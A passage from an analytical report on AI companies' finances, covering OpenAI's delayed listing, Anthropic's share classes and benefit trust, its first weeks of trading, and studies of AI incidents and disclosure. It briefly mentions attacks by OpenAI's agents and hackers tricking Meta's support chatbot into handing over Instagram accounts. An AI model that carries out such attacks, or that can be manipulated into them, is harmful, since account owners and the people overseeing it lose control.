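The postponement upset some investors. SoftBank, which expected to have about $65 billion in OpenAI by October, saw its shares fall by as much as 13% after the June reports of the delay. Shares in Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs also slipped. The 13% fall was measured at the day's low and isn't adjusted for the wider market, so the true effect on SoftBank may have been smaller. Still, SoftBank's shareholders were apparently eager for a flotation weeks before the Hugging Face incident became public.

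OpenAI's private fundraising gives more recent evidence of investors' confidence. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors had shown less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. EconoTimes doesn't give a source for these figures.

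It would be easy to blame the safety controversies for this, since the round coincided with the subpoena, the dismissals and the lawsuits by eight states. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI asked for too much. It had recently spent nearly $7 billion buying shares from its own staff at a valuation of $852 billion, or 21 times August's annualised revenue. A valuation of $1.4 trillion would have been 35 times that revenue:

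$1,400 billion ÷ $40 billion = 35

Revenue had probably grown by September, but not by enough to justify a price 64% higher. Anthropic, which was growing faster, was also about to offer investors shares they could sell at any time. The controversies may have contributed to investors' reluctance, but nobody has published what the reluctant investors said. The reduced target is still 47% above the March valuation, so investors hadn't abandoned OpenAI, though they hadn't yet agreed to pay that price.

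A lower valuation would cost the existing owners little in a $20 billion round. If the valuations exclude the new money, new investors would get 1.41% of the company at $1.4 trillion and 1.57% at $1.25 trillion, a difference worth about $2 billion. In a $75 billion flotation, the same fall in valuation would cost the existing owners nearly $8 billion, which is one reason to wait for a better price before selling that many shares.

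Altman said OpenAI felt no pressure to go public, which is believable given the money it raised in March. The share purchases also reduced the pressure, because employees who can sell shares to the company have less reason to demand a flotation. Some of them sold more than $10 million worth. But the delay holds back Amazon's conditional $35 billion unless OpenAI first reaches the technological milestone in their deal. That sum is more than OpenAI was trying to raise in the autumn.

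OpenAI probably first considered postponing its flotation because of the price. The safety incidents and departures then seem to have made a 2026 listing even less attractive.

The delay also keeps OpenAI's prospectus private. In a public version, OpenAI would have to warn investors about material risks, which might well include the agent incidents, the investigations and the Foundation's power to halt a release. Until OpenAI publishes one, outsiders have to rely on leaks, court filings and what its assessors are allowed to publish.

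## Anthropic's stock market flotation

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, while OpenAI's was still confidential. The prospectus described who controls the company and what its safety commitments might cost investors, and Anthropic could be sued if the document misled them. The shares started trading on 19 November, after which the daily share price could reflect controversies at the company.

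### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, which mostly separate the right to share in profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mostly "strategic business partners" such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
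| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

The general vote decides shareholder proposals and elects three of the seven directors, while the Trust chooses the other four. The founders win the general vote whenever most of them agree. Anthropic warned that ordinary shareholders' votes will generally not change the result (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

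If most of the founders can't agree, their votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose that 60% of Class A votes favour a proposal:

founders united against it: 60% × 49.9% = 30% in favour, so it fails

founders deadlocked: 60% × 49.9% + 60% × 50.1% = 60% in favour, so it passes

Public shareholders therefore matter only if the founders fall out with each other.

The founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but this won't reduce their votes, because the Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote however few other shares they own. The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

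The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites two people familiar with the plan who said the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders. The Trust's board majority already provided some of that insulation. The Class F share added control over the other three seats and over shareholder proposals, so it protects the founders' own position as well as the company's mission.

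According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in Class N shares. Seven companies bought another $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the flotation: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. Five of them already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. Their contracts cover, for example, when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, so they have more influence as suppliers than as shareholders.

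Investors had already promised some of the money in the private sale. Google's purchase of about $10 billion halved its remaining $20 billion financing commitment to Anthropic, and AMD's $2.5 billion counts towards an earlier commitment of up to $5 billion. Anthropic gained by getting this money immediately, without having to meet the original conditions.

Anthropic expected to net about $117 billion from the two sales after fees and expenses. Mowshowitz says it already had $131 billion on hand, while Tully counted $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. With either figure, the total is more than three times the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September. A fall in the share price would therefore take a long time to cause a cash shortage.

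### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023 Anthropic said it wanted the Trust to focus on "extreme events" rather than ordinary commercial strategy. For example, the Trust could make sure that the company's leaders had an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks, rather than prioritize being first to market above everything else (Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*). Morley and colleagues, who helped design the Trust, called it "a kind of modest experiment".

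At first the Trust could elect only some of the directors. Since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of the seven, but for much of the year it did not fill all four seats. It appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April. Jay Kreps resigned from another of its seats in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's reading of the company's charter, reports that his seat was still empty in early October. The Trust's directors then held three of the six filled seats. The charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Although the Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, Amodei would have won a tied vote between its directors and the other three.

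Zinner notes that one of the Trust's four board seats requires additional approval. Without that seat, the Trust would have only three of seven directors, so whoever can withhold the approval might be able to deny it control of the board.

The Trust has places for five trustees and had filled four of them by the flotation:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
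- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

Anthropic told investors that the trustees' expertise is meant to include AI safety, but none of the four is known mainly for work on that subject. Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees who can't judge a technical argument about a model's dangers will depend on people who can, most of whom work for Anthropic or its competitors. But Bernanke and Fontaine probably know more than most AI researchers about institutions under pressure, and the Trust can get technical advice from outside.

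Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. They must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. Nasdaq normally requires this committee to be independent, but it exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story). The founders therefore learn of new trustees in advance, though Zinner describes a right to notice but no veto.

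Accounts of the Trust's power differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the Trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that Anthropic's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions may be accurate, since Anthropic's safety framework requires the Trust to approve some Risk Reports before the company can go ahead with a model. That power comes from a policy Anthropic revised four times between April and July, so it is less secure than the Trust's right to elect directors.

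### Who can overrule the Trust

Critics have long suspected that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less power than the company implies. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, on terms that Anthropic hadn't published. Morley and colleagues had described this power as a safeguard for shareholders. Shareholders need a supermajority to use it, and the required size grows over time because, they argued, the company will need to be more firmly committed to its mission as its technology becomes more powerful.

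The charter that loops read in October gave shareholders no way to override the Trust. They could turn its special share into an ordinary one only if the Trust agreed. Loops concluded that any power to dissolve the Trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. A separate voting agreement, also secret, might have limited which directors the Trust could choose.

In June, Fortune (2026) called the investors' power to end the Trust a "kill switch". Harvard scholars Fried and Reiter considered this power an advantage over OpenAI's structure because it protects investors from reckless trustees. But the flotation changed who could use it. If the Class F votes count toward the required supermajority, outside investors can't reach that threshold without the founders. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, since the employees'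 Class E shares vote on a few matters of this kind.

That is a weaker check on the founders than the Trust first appears to offer. It could still be useful, because the founders would have to persuade their staff, many of whom joined the company out of concern about AI safety. But at OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff, who had no formal vote, sided with the chief executive against the directors who had dismissed him.

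Anthropic also planned for when the Class F share no longer exists. The board will then divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms, so even if shareholders could elect every director, they would need at least two annual elections to replace a majority. If someone who doesn't share Anthropic's mission acquired the Trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, but Delaware law gives them so much discretion over that duty that this would offer very little protection.

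### If the board delays a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that would add $20 billion to its annualised revenue. Safety tests give worrying results, and the board delays the release by three months, which costs the company up to $5 billion in revenue. Holders of 70% of the Class A shares object.

| Who | What they could do | What they couldn't do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The board | Keep, shorten or extend the delay, or dismiss the chief executive | |
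| The Trust | Replace its own directors and advise the company | Run the company or set its strategy |
| The founders | Defeat shareholder proposals and replace the other three directors | Replace the Trust's directors by themselves |
| Employees | Vote on limited matters, perhaps help the founders overrule the Trust, or resign | Vote on the delay itself |
| Class A shareholders | Vote, sell their shares, or sue if they own enough | Win a vote against united founders |
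| Amazon, Google and other Class N holders | Sell their shares or use their rights under contracts | Vote on most matters |
| Users and the public | Complain to the press, politicians and regulators | Sue over the board's balance between profit and safety |

If the founders support the delay, the unhappy shareholders lose. Their 70% of the Class A votes is only 35% of the general vote:

70% × 49.9% = 35%

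Investors could sue if together they owned at least $2 million worth of shares, which is about 16,500 shares at early December's price. But the directors could point to the test results and to their legal duty to weigh the public's interests, and a court would very probably defer to them.

Selling the shares might work better than suing. A lower share price would reduce the value of employees' pay and make it easier for rivals to recruit them. It would also make raising money by issuing new shares more expensive, though Anthropic has enough cash to wait.

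The delay would be much less secure if the founders opposed it. The Trust's four directors could outvote the other three, but the founders hold the top jobs and know far more about the model. They could argue that the tests were misleading, persuade one of the four directors, or ask the staff to help them overrule the Trust. Employees who own shares would have a financial reason to agree.

The board's safety and risk committee would probably look at the test results first. In October its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, so it too would depend heavily on technical advice.

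Anthropic's structure protects a cautious board from outside investors quite well, but it does much less to make the board cautious. Suppose the board instead releases the model despite the worrying tests. The Trust could replace its directors, but perhaps only after the release. Shareholders could sue the board for giving too little weight to the public, but they would face the same deferential standard. The people most likely to suffer would have no formal say.

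### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic warned investors that they could lose money if it was too cautious or not cautious enough. It said it would balance profits against "the public good", and encouraged buyers "not to think of your purchase in purely transactional terms" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). These statements prepare shareholders for decisions that cost them money. They also help Anthropic's lawyers, because a shareholder who sues over such a decision will find it hard to claim surprise.

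Anthropic's warnings about the technology included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Ordinary risk factors describe events that would hurt the company but that its shareholders would survive. Investors can't do much with a warning about human extinction, because no discount on the shares would compensate for it. Warnings about smaller disasters that Anthropic might survive, such as an accident that led to huge damages its insurance didn't cover, are more useful.

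Politics was prominent enough to appear in the headline of *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Anthropic's warnings about the supply-chain risk designation and political retaliation for its views on safety were more credible than most such warnings because the government had already punished the company once.

Chakravorti complained that the prospectus dwelt on the risks to investors and offered little to everyone else. Mowshowitz objected to its tone. He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company, and that it had played down both the danger and its willingness to "pay real costs for safety".

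A prospectus serves two purposes, and each critic noticed a different one. The risk factors protect the company from lawsuits, so its lawyers list every danger they can think of. The description of the business is meant to persuade people to buy shares, so it tends to make the same dangers sound manageable. Neither part is a reliable guide to what Anthropic would give up for safety.

Mowshowitz's reading also shows how quickly a prospectus can go out of date. In October he concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was imposing several delays on itself, though they were short.

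Another passage in the prospectus worries people who fear that AI will soon build its own successors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if the plan failed. Amodei cited the same process as a reason to slow down. A shareholder who believed the prospectus would have good grounds to object to a long delay in using new models for research. Amodei's 14-day wait is too short to test whether shareholders would object.

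### Did the structure lower the price?

Some analysts expected Anthropic's unusual governance to put investors off. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors could discount the shares because the company is a public benefit corporation. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance but thought the final score could be between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. It was waiting to learn, among other things, whether the founders would take control.

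The sale itself showed no obvious discount. Anthropic had suggested a price of $70 to $78 a share and charged $83. Dina reports that investors had ordered close to seven times the shares on offer. They also paid a slightly higher multiple of revenue than in May. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion:

annualised revenue = 4 × $16.8 billion = $67.2 billion

multiple at the offer price = $1,490 billion ÷ $67.2 billion = 22

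In May the multiple was 20.5, based on more recent revenue. Anthropic was growing fast, so November's multiple would have been below 22 if it had used the latest month's revenue. The two multiples would probably be about the same if calculated the same way.

The offer price valued Anthropic about 25% below the $2 trillion that investors had expected over the summer. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies dominated by technology, had fallen 13% since early October. If Anthropic's value moves twice as much as the index, that fall alone would explain the whole gap, so the founders' plan for extra votes, which became known in August, may not have caused it. Anthropic's growth had also slowed. Revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, which was disappointing by the company's standards, and its expected value on prediction markets fell by about 4% when the figure came out.

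Research on other companies doesn't suggest that founder control deters investors. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology flotations since 1980. Shares in companies with more than one share class beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in companies with a single class lagged by 2.4 points. Founders can usually keep control only if investors badly want their shares, so these companies may have been better businesses. The data also provide little evidence about a trust that can elect most of the board, because hardly any company has one.

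Anthropic's governance may still have lowered the price a little. Finding out would require comparing Anthropic with an otherwise identical company without the Trust or the Class F share.

### The first two weeks of trading

Anthropic set the offer price on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began the next day. The values in the table assume 17.95 billion shares, which is the Financial Times' valuation of $1.49 trillion divided by $83 a share. The multiples use annualised third-quarter revenue.

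| Date | Share price | Approximate value | Multiple of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $1.49 trillion | 22 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $2.00 trillion | 30 |
| 19 November, close | About $97 | $1.74 trillion | 26 |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | $1.60 trillion | 24 |
| Week of 23 November, lowest price | $73.85 | $1.33 trillion | 20 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.91 trillion | 28 |
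| 3 December | About $120 | $2.15 trillion | 32 |

The shares first fell below the offer price on 24 November. The low and the 30 November close come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The site also says the shares had just passed $100 for the first time, which is true only of closing prices because they had opened above $100 on their first day.

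Anthropic's latest share price is slightly uncertain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that the shares reached $123.18 on 3 December and "closed" at $119.68, but the article was published about three hours before the market closed. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) gives a price of $121 for the same day.

An investor who bought at the offer price and held on was up about 45% after two weeks, while one who bought at the first trade and sold at the low lost a third of their money in less than a week.

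Press reports of the company's value varied widely, mostly because journalists counted different shares. The $1.49 trillion figure is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued, such as those employees can claim later. Excluding those shares gives a lower value, and also excluding the Class N shares would lower it much further, because Amazon and Google alone own 28% of the company.

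Automated figures were worse. Around midday on 19 November, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* displayed a market value of $1.27 trillion and 7.58 billion shares. Those numbers imply a share price of $168:

$1,270 billion ÷ 7.58 billion = $168

The shares had never traded above $115.10. The page also showed a current price of $96, lower than the day's "low" of $97.03, so it was evidently updating its figures at different times.

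Reports of how much Anthropic raised differ because the early figure of $81.3 billion left out the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. The banks bought all of these shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion, and the private sale brought it to $119.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). All three figures exceed the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. About $2 billion of the money went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares.

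### Why the shares fell and recovered

The shares fell about 24% from the first day's close to the following week's low. A Pentagon official criticised Anthropic on television around that time, but the timing alone does not establish that the company's dispute with the military caused the fall.

The official's criticism is unlikely to have been the main cause of the week's fall in the share price. Investors had known about the dispute for nine months, and Anthropic had described it at length in the prospectus. The company had once expected more than $150 million a year from Department of Defense contracts, equal to about 0.2% of its annualised revenue by the autumn, and had already lost nearly all of that business. The remarks should have had little effect on the price unless investors took them as a sign of new punishment, such as another attempt to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic.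 Minute-by-minute prices around the broadcast would test this better than the fall over the whole week.

The decline in the wider market is a better explanation, but it probably doesn't account for the whole loss. Technology shares had been falling for weeks, and a leadership crisis at Nvidia gave investors another reason to worry about AI companies. Nvidia is one of Anthropic's suppliers and shareholders, so trouble there could affect Anthropic directly as well as through investor sentiment. But even if Anthropic's shares moved twice as much as the market, the market would have had to fall 12% in about four trading days to explain the whole loss, and the Nasdaq 100 had taken about six weeks to fall 13%.

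Much of the rest was probably the first day's excitement wearing off. The flotation had sold only 6% to 7% of the company's shares, and hundreds of millions of them changed hands on the first morning. When so few shares are available, a few eager buyers can push the price up a long way, and it can fall quickly once they stop buying.

Anthropic's high multiple of revenue also made its shares sensitive to small changes in opinion. In a standard simplified formula, a company's value is its yearly cash flow divided by the gap between the return investors require and the rate at which the cash flow grows forever. Suppose that investors require 10%, and compare a company growing at 7% a year with one growing at 2%:

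fast-growing company: 1 ÷ (10% − 7%) = 33 times cash flow

slow-growing company: 1 ÷ (10% − 2%) = 12.5 times cash flow

If nervous investors begin to require a 10.5% return, the fast-growing company's value falls by 14% and the slow-growing one's by only 6%. Anthropic is growing far faster than 7%, and nobody expects that to last forever, but the same principle means its share price can move a great deal without any news about the company.

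The recovery supports this explanation. The shares rose by more than 10% on 27 November and another 15.9% on 30 November. If lasting fear of the government had caused the fall, the shares probably would not have regained most of the loss in two trading days.

The second of those rises came on the day Amodei published his essay about Anthropic's own delays. Even if the market had risen 2% and Anthropic's shares normally moved twice as much as the market, the abnormal return would have been about 12%. That is fairly good evidence that the essay didn't frighten investors. It doesn't show that they liked the delays, because the rally had begun before the essay came out, and the delays were too short to cost much.

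The rise in early December has other possible causes, which have little to do with whether investors trusted Anthropic more than they had a week earlier. *IPO-Absturz vergessen (2026)* suggests that Anthropic's expected entry into the Nasdaq 100 could push the shares up further. Funds that track the index would have to buy the shares regardless of the company's safety record, and other investors may have bought first to sell to those funds. EconoTimes also mentions a push by technology companies for new kinds of encryption, and a statement by US agencies that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption now in use.

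### An insider's warning

Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", resigned in September, two months before the flotation. Anthropic had no public share price then, so an event study can't measure how investors reacted to his resignation.

The flotation is only weak evidence about how public controversies affect investor confidence. Investors had heard Coxon's warning by November and still ordered far more shares than Anthropic was selling. His resignation could have contributed to the gap between the $2 trillion valuation they had expected in the summer and the $1.49 trillion at which they bought, but the falling market and slower growth are much simpler explanations. Coxon's warning was also about AI companies in general, so an investor who took it seriously would have had as much reason to avoid Google or OpenAI as Anthropic.

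The warning is more likely to have affected Anthropic's policies, since Amodei published his first essay on slowing down days later. But he gave the attacks by OpenAI's agents as one of his reasons, so Coxon may have affected only the timing or wording of promises Anthropic was already considering.

His resignation left no visible trace in the company's formal safety rules, which Anthropic last revised in July.

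## What studies of many AI incidents find about share prices and disclosure

A single share price on a single day nearly always has several possible explanations, as with Alphabet's falls after the Bard and Gemini mistakes. Researchers can reduce this problem by averaging over many incidents. If the abnormal return after one incident has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the average over 100 unrelated incidents has a standard deviation of only 0.2 points:

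2 ÷ √100 = 0.2

A typical share-price loss of 0.9% would be obvious across a hundred incidents, though too small to detect in one. However, the available studies of AI incidents are either small or measure something slightly different.

### Share prices

The largest reported fall comes from a study of only five US firms. In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) found that AI incidents reduced these firms' share value by 21.04% on average over a short period. For comparison, Alphabet's largest ever one-day fall was about 12%. The financial industry as a whole lost only 0.13% over three days.

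With five firms, one disaster can produce the whole average. Suppose that four firms lost 2% each and the fifth lost 97% because it was going bankrupt anyway:

(4 × 2% + 97%) ÷ 5 = 21%

In this invented example, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 74% to a gain of 32%, so the data would be compatible with no effect. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than firms without them. The incidents may have caused those problems, but struggling firms may also be more likely to have incidents.

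Cyber incidents provide a much longer record. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues used news headlines to find incidents at listed companies between 2012 and 2022. The companies lost an average of 0.89% of their market value, a total of $277 billion over the period. This result was highly statistically significant in the simplest tests, but not after the researchers corrected for the fact that incidents can make share prices more volatile and that the affected companies' shares tend to move together.

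The second problem is easy to underestimate. Suppose that there were 100 incidents and that the abnormal returns of any two had a correlation of just 0.05:

standard deviation of the average = 0.2 × √(1 + 99 × 0.05) = 0.49

A loss of 0.89% is 4.5 standard deviations from zero if the incidents are unrelated, but only 1.8 if they are slightly related. Researchers normally want about 2, so even a slight relationship between the incidents makes chance a plausible explanation for the loss.

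Data breaches still stood out after the corrections, with an average loss of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. Companies in the health sector lost 5.2%. Maréchal and colleagues tested many groupings, including incident type, industry and year, so a few would probably have looked significant by chance. But the result for data breaches makes sense, because the victims know who they are and can sue or take their business elsewhere. By the same logic, an AI company that leaked its users' private conversations should lose more than one whose chatbot gave bad advice about politics, though a study of cyber incidents can't confirm this.

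Investors may also react less to an incident when the company has warned them of the risk. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026) found smaller share price movements after AI incidents if the company had already disclosed the risk. Perhaps investors had already allowed for it in the price. But companies choose what to disclose, and those that disclose the most are mostly very large, so one incident matters little to them. In that paper's data, eight companies account for 87% of the incidents whose type of risk appeared in filings. A fair test would compare similar incidents at companies of similar size, only some of which had warned investors. If the warnings themselves make the difference, Anthropic's very long list of risk factors should make its shares less sensitive to future incidents.

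*The Social Risks* (2026) examines how US share prices reacted to ChatGPT's release in November 2022, before any particular incident. It sorted companies by ESG score and followed their shares for two weeks after the release. The lowest-scoring fifth had abnormal returns of −2.9%, while the highest-scoring fifth gained about 1.0%. Investors may have expected AI to cause more trouble for companies that manage social risks badly. However, the returns all come from the same two weeks, so other news that favoured high-scoring companies could have produced the same gap.

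In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) asked whether investors require a higher return from companies whose shares are sensitive to news about AI risk. Harm that affects only one company shouldn't raise the return they require, because investors can protect themselves by owning shares in many companies. But they may want compensation for a danger that affects many companies at once, since it is harder to avoid.

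Shen found 7,787 articles about AI risk in the Wall Street Journal from 2016 to 2025 and used software to group them by theme. She matched the themes to seven broad types of risk, four of which had enough news to study: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social, economic and environmental harm. She then estimated how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in each kind of news. Only misinformation gave a reliable result. The shares most sensitive to misinformation news beat the least sensitive by 0.49% to 0.57% a month, or 6% to 7% a year, after adjusting for other known influences on returns.

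The study's main weakness is that its "misinformation" measure may not track misinformation. The measure's peaks mostly came from news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU AI Act and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen suggests that investors were responding to how clear the future rules looked. The study also produced no measure for failures of AI systems themselves, the category closest to many of the controversies at frontier AI companies. The study therefore supports the idea that regulation matters to investors, but it can't show how much an unsafe model costs its developer.

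### Which harms companies disclose

Share prices can reflect only what investors know, and some of that comes from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Listed companies have to describe their most significant risks in their annual reports. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) notes that false or incomplete disclosures can lead to SEC action, private lawsuits or criminal charges. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72% of S&P 500 companies described AI as a material risk, up from 12% in 2023. The risk they cited most often was damage to their reputation.

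Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether such warnings match the harm AI does. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies, then sorted both into the same 24 types of risk. Claude models did most of the sorting, and their labels agreed closely with a human's on samples of 100. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports before and after the incident.

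| When did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after it | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before it | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Two incidents from November 2024 help explain the gaps. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die after he asked for help with his homework. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, which threatened their revenue and press freedom. Alphabet had already warned investors that its AI might produce "harmful content", so the study counts the Gemini incident as a disclosed type of risk. Alphabet's filings contained no warning about the kind of harm the Turkish outlets suffered, before or after it happened.

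The harm to the Turkish press may well have been more serious, but materiality depends on what matters to investors. A chatbot that threatens people can drive away customers and attract lawsuits, whereas news outlets that lose readers have no obvious way to recover their losses from Alphabet.

The size of the company matters too, because the law considers both how likely a loss is and how large it would be. Suppose that a harm has a 10% chance of leading to a $500 million fine:

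expected loss = 10% × $500 million = $50 million

Fifty million dollars is less than 0.02% of Alphabet's 2022 revenue, but half the revenue of a company that earns $100 million a year. The smaller company would probably have to warn its investors about the harm, while Alphabet could leave it out of its disclosures, even though the victims would suffer just as much in both cases.

The rest of the sample follows a similar pattern. Companies disclosed the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors, breaks down or is successfully attacked. They did so for only 2% of "social system harms", which include disinformation, surveillance, damage to the supply of reliable information, and the concentration of power. The table shows how the share of incidents for which companies did not disclose the type of risk changed over time.

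| Kind of harm | Undisclosed in earlier years | Undisclosed more recently |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System failures | 61% (2016–2019) | 19% (2024–2026) |
| Discriminatory or toxic treatment of social groups | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

The 50% figure therefore averages over a decade in which disclosure improved a great deal. In the first half of 2026, only 26% of incidents involved a type of risk that the company had never disclosed. This improvement is roughly what Freiberg, Rogers and Serafeim's framework predicts for discrimination, which became material as public pressure and regulation grew. Social system harms don't seem to have started becoming material in the same way.

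Companies rarely seem to have begun disclosing AI risks because of their own incidents. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a type of risk it hadn't mentioned before, only 6% came within a year after a similar incident of its own. The share of companies disclosing any harm from AI rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026, and different types of risk entered the filings at about the same time. ChatGPT's release probably had more influence, though several new laws and government orders arrived in the same period.

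The share of system failures that matched an earlier warning also overstates how well companies anticipated them, because a company that warns about everything will match most of its incidents by luck. When the researchers randomly shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents, 54% of system failures still matched an earlier warning, compared with 62% in reality. For social system harms, the figure was 29% after shuffling and 1% in reality, so luck can't explain why earlier warnings so rarely covered them.

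Many of the matches were also vague. For example, the study counted Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" as covering the false answers its Bing chatbot gave in long conversations. If the study had required a closer match, it would have found even less disclosure.

The study's main weakness is that it measures what companies disclosed, not what the harms cost them. A company that left out a harm may have lost no money from it, or may have lost money and not reported it. The databases also depend on press coverage, and Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents.

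### Why filings rarely mention the incident itself

Reports of actual incidents are much more useful than warnings that something could go wrong. To look for such reports, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 US-listed companies and searched each company's filings in the 12 months after each incident.

Four incidents (1.3%) were recognisable in the filings, and three more appeared only as a lawsuit or another legal consequence. For 278 incidents, the filings contained general language about similar technology or similar harm, but that language matched both for only 84 of them. Allmendinger and colleagues got a similar result from a larger sample, in which companies themselves reported 1.7% of incidents.

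The few incidents that companies reported had mostly affected their accounts or led to formal legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million from its driverless-car business, Cruise. It's less clear whether companies report incidents more often when the victims suffer more. Companies disclosed, in some form, 2 of the 42 most severe incidents and 4 of the 215 least severe. The rate is higher for the severe ones, but with so few disclosures the difference could easily be due to chance.

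This study also started from press coverage, and it didn't search earnings calls, company websites or most press releases. Investors may therefore have learned about some of the incidents elsewhere. Chincholikar and Chawla don't claim that the companies broke the law, since many of the incidents were probably not material.

The law gives companies some reason to be vague. Shareholders can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, though the SEC can still enforce its disclosure requirements. But a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had described the misuse of user data this way.

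A company may add little to its filings after an incident. In April 2026, for example, hackers tricked Meta's AI support chatbot into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. Meta's January filing had said that its AI projects and other new products "may introduce" vulnerabilities. The 30 April filing changed this to "have introduced", but the revised passage did not describe the attack, and the change may have been unrelated to the attack.

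The SEC has a stricter rule for cyber incidents, which since 2023 has required companies to report material ones within four days. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar rule for AI. It would probably make many more individual incidents public, but it would still leave out the Turkish news outlets' losses if those weren't material to Alphabet.

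### What organisations do after an incident

Filings also reveal little about whether companies fix the problem. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses news reports instead. The researchers took 9,705 entries from the same three databases as Allmendinger's team, with one article for each. They used a language model to pick out the responses and classified 6,893 of the entries.

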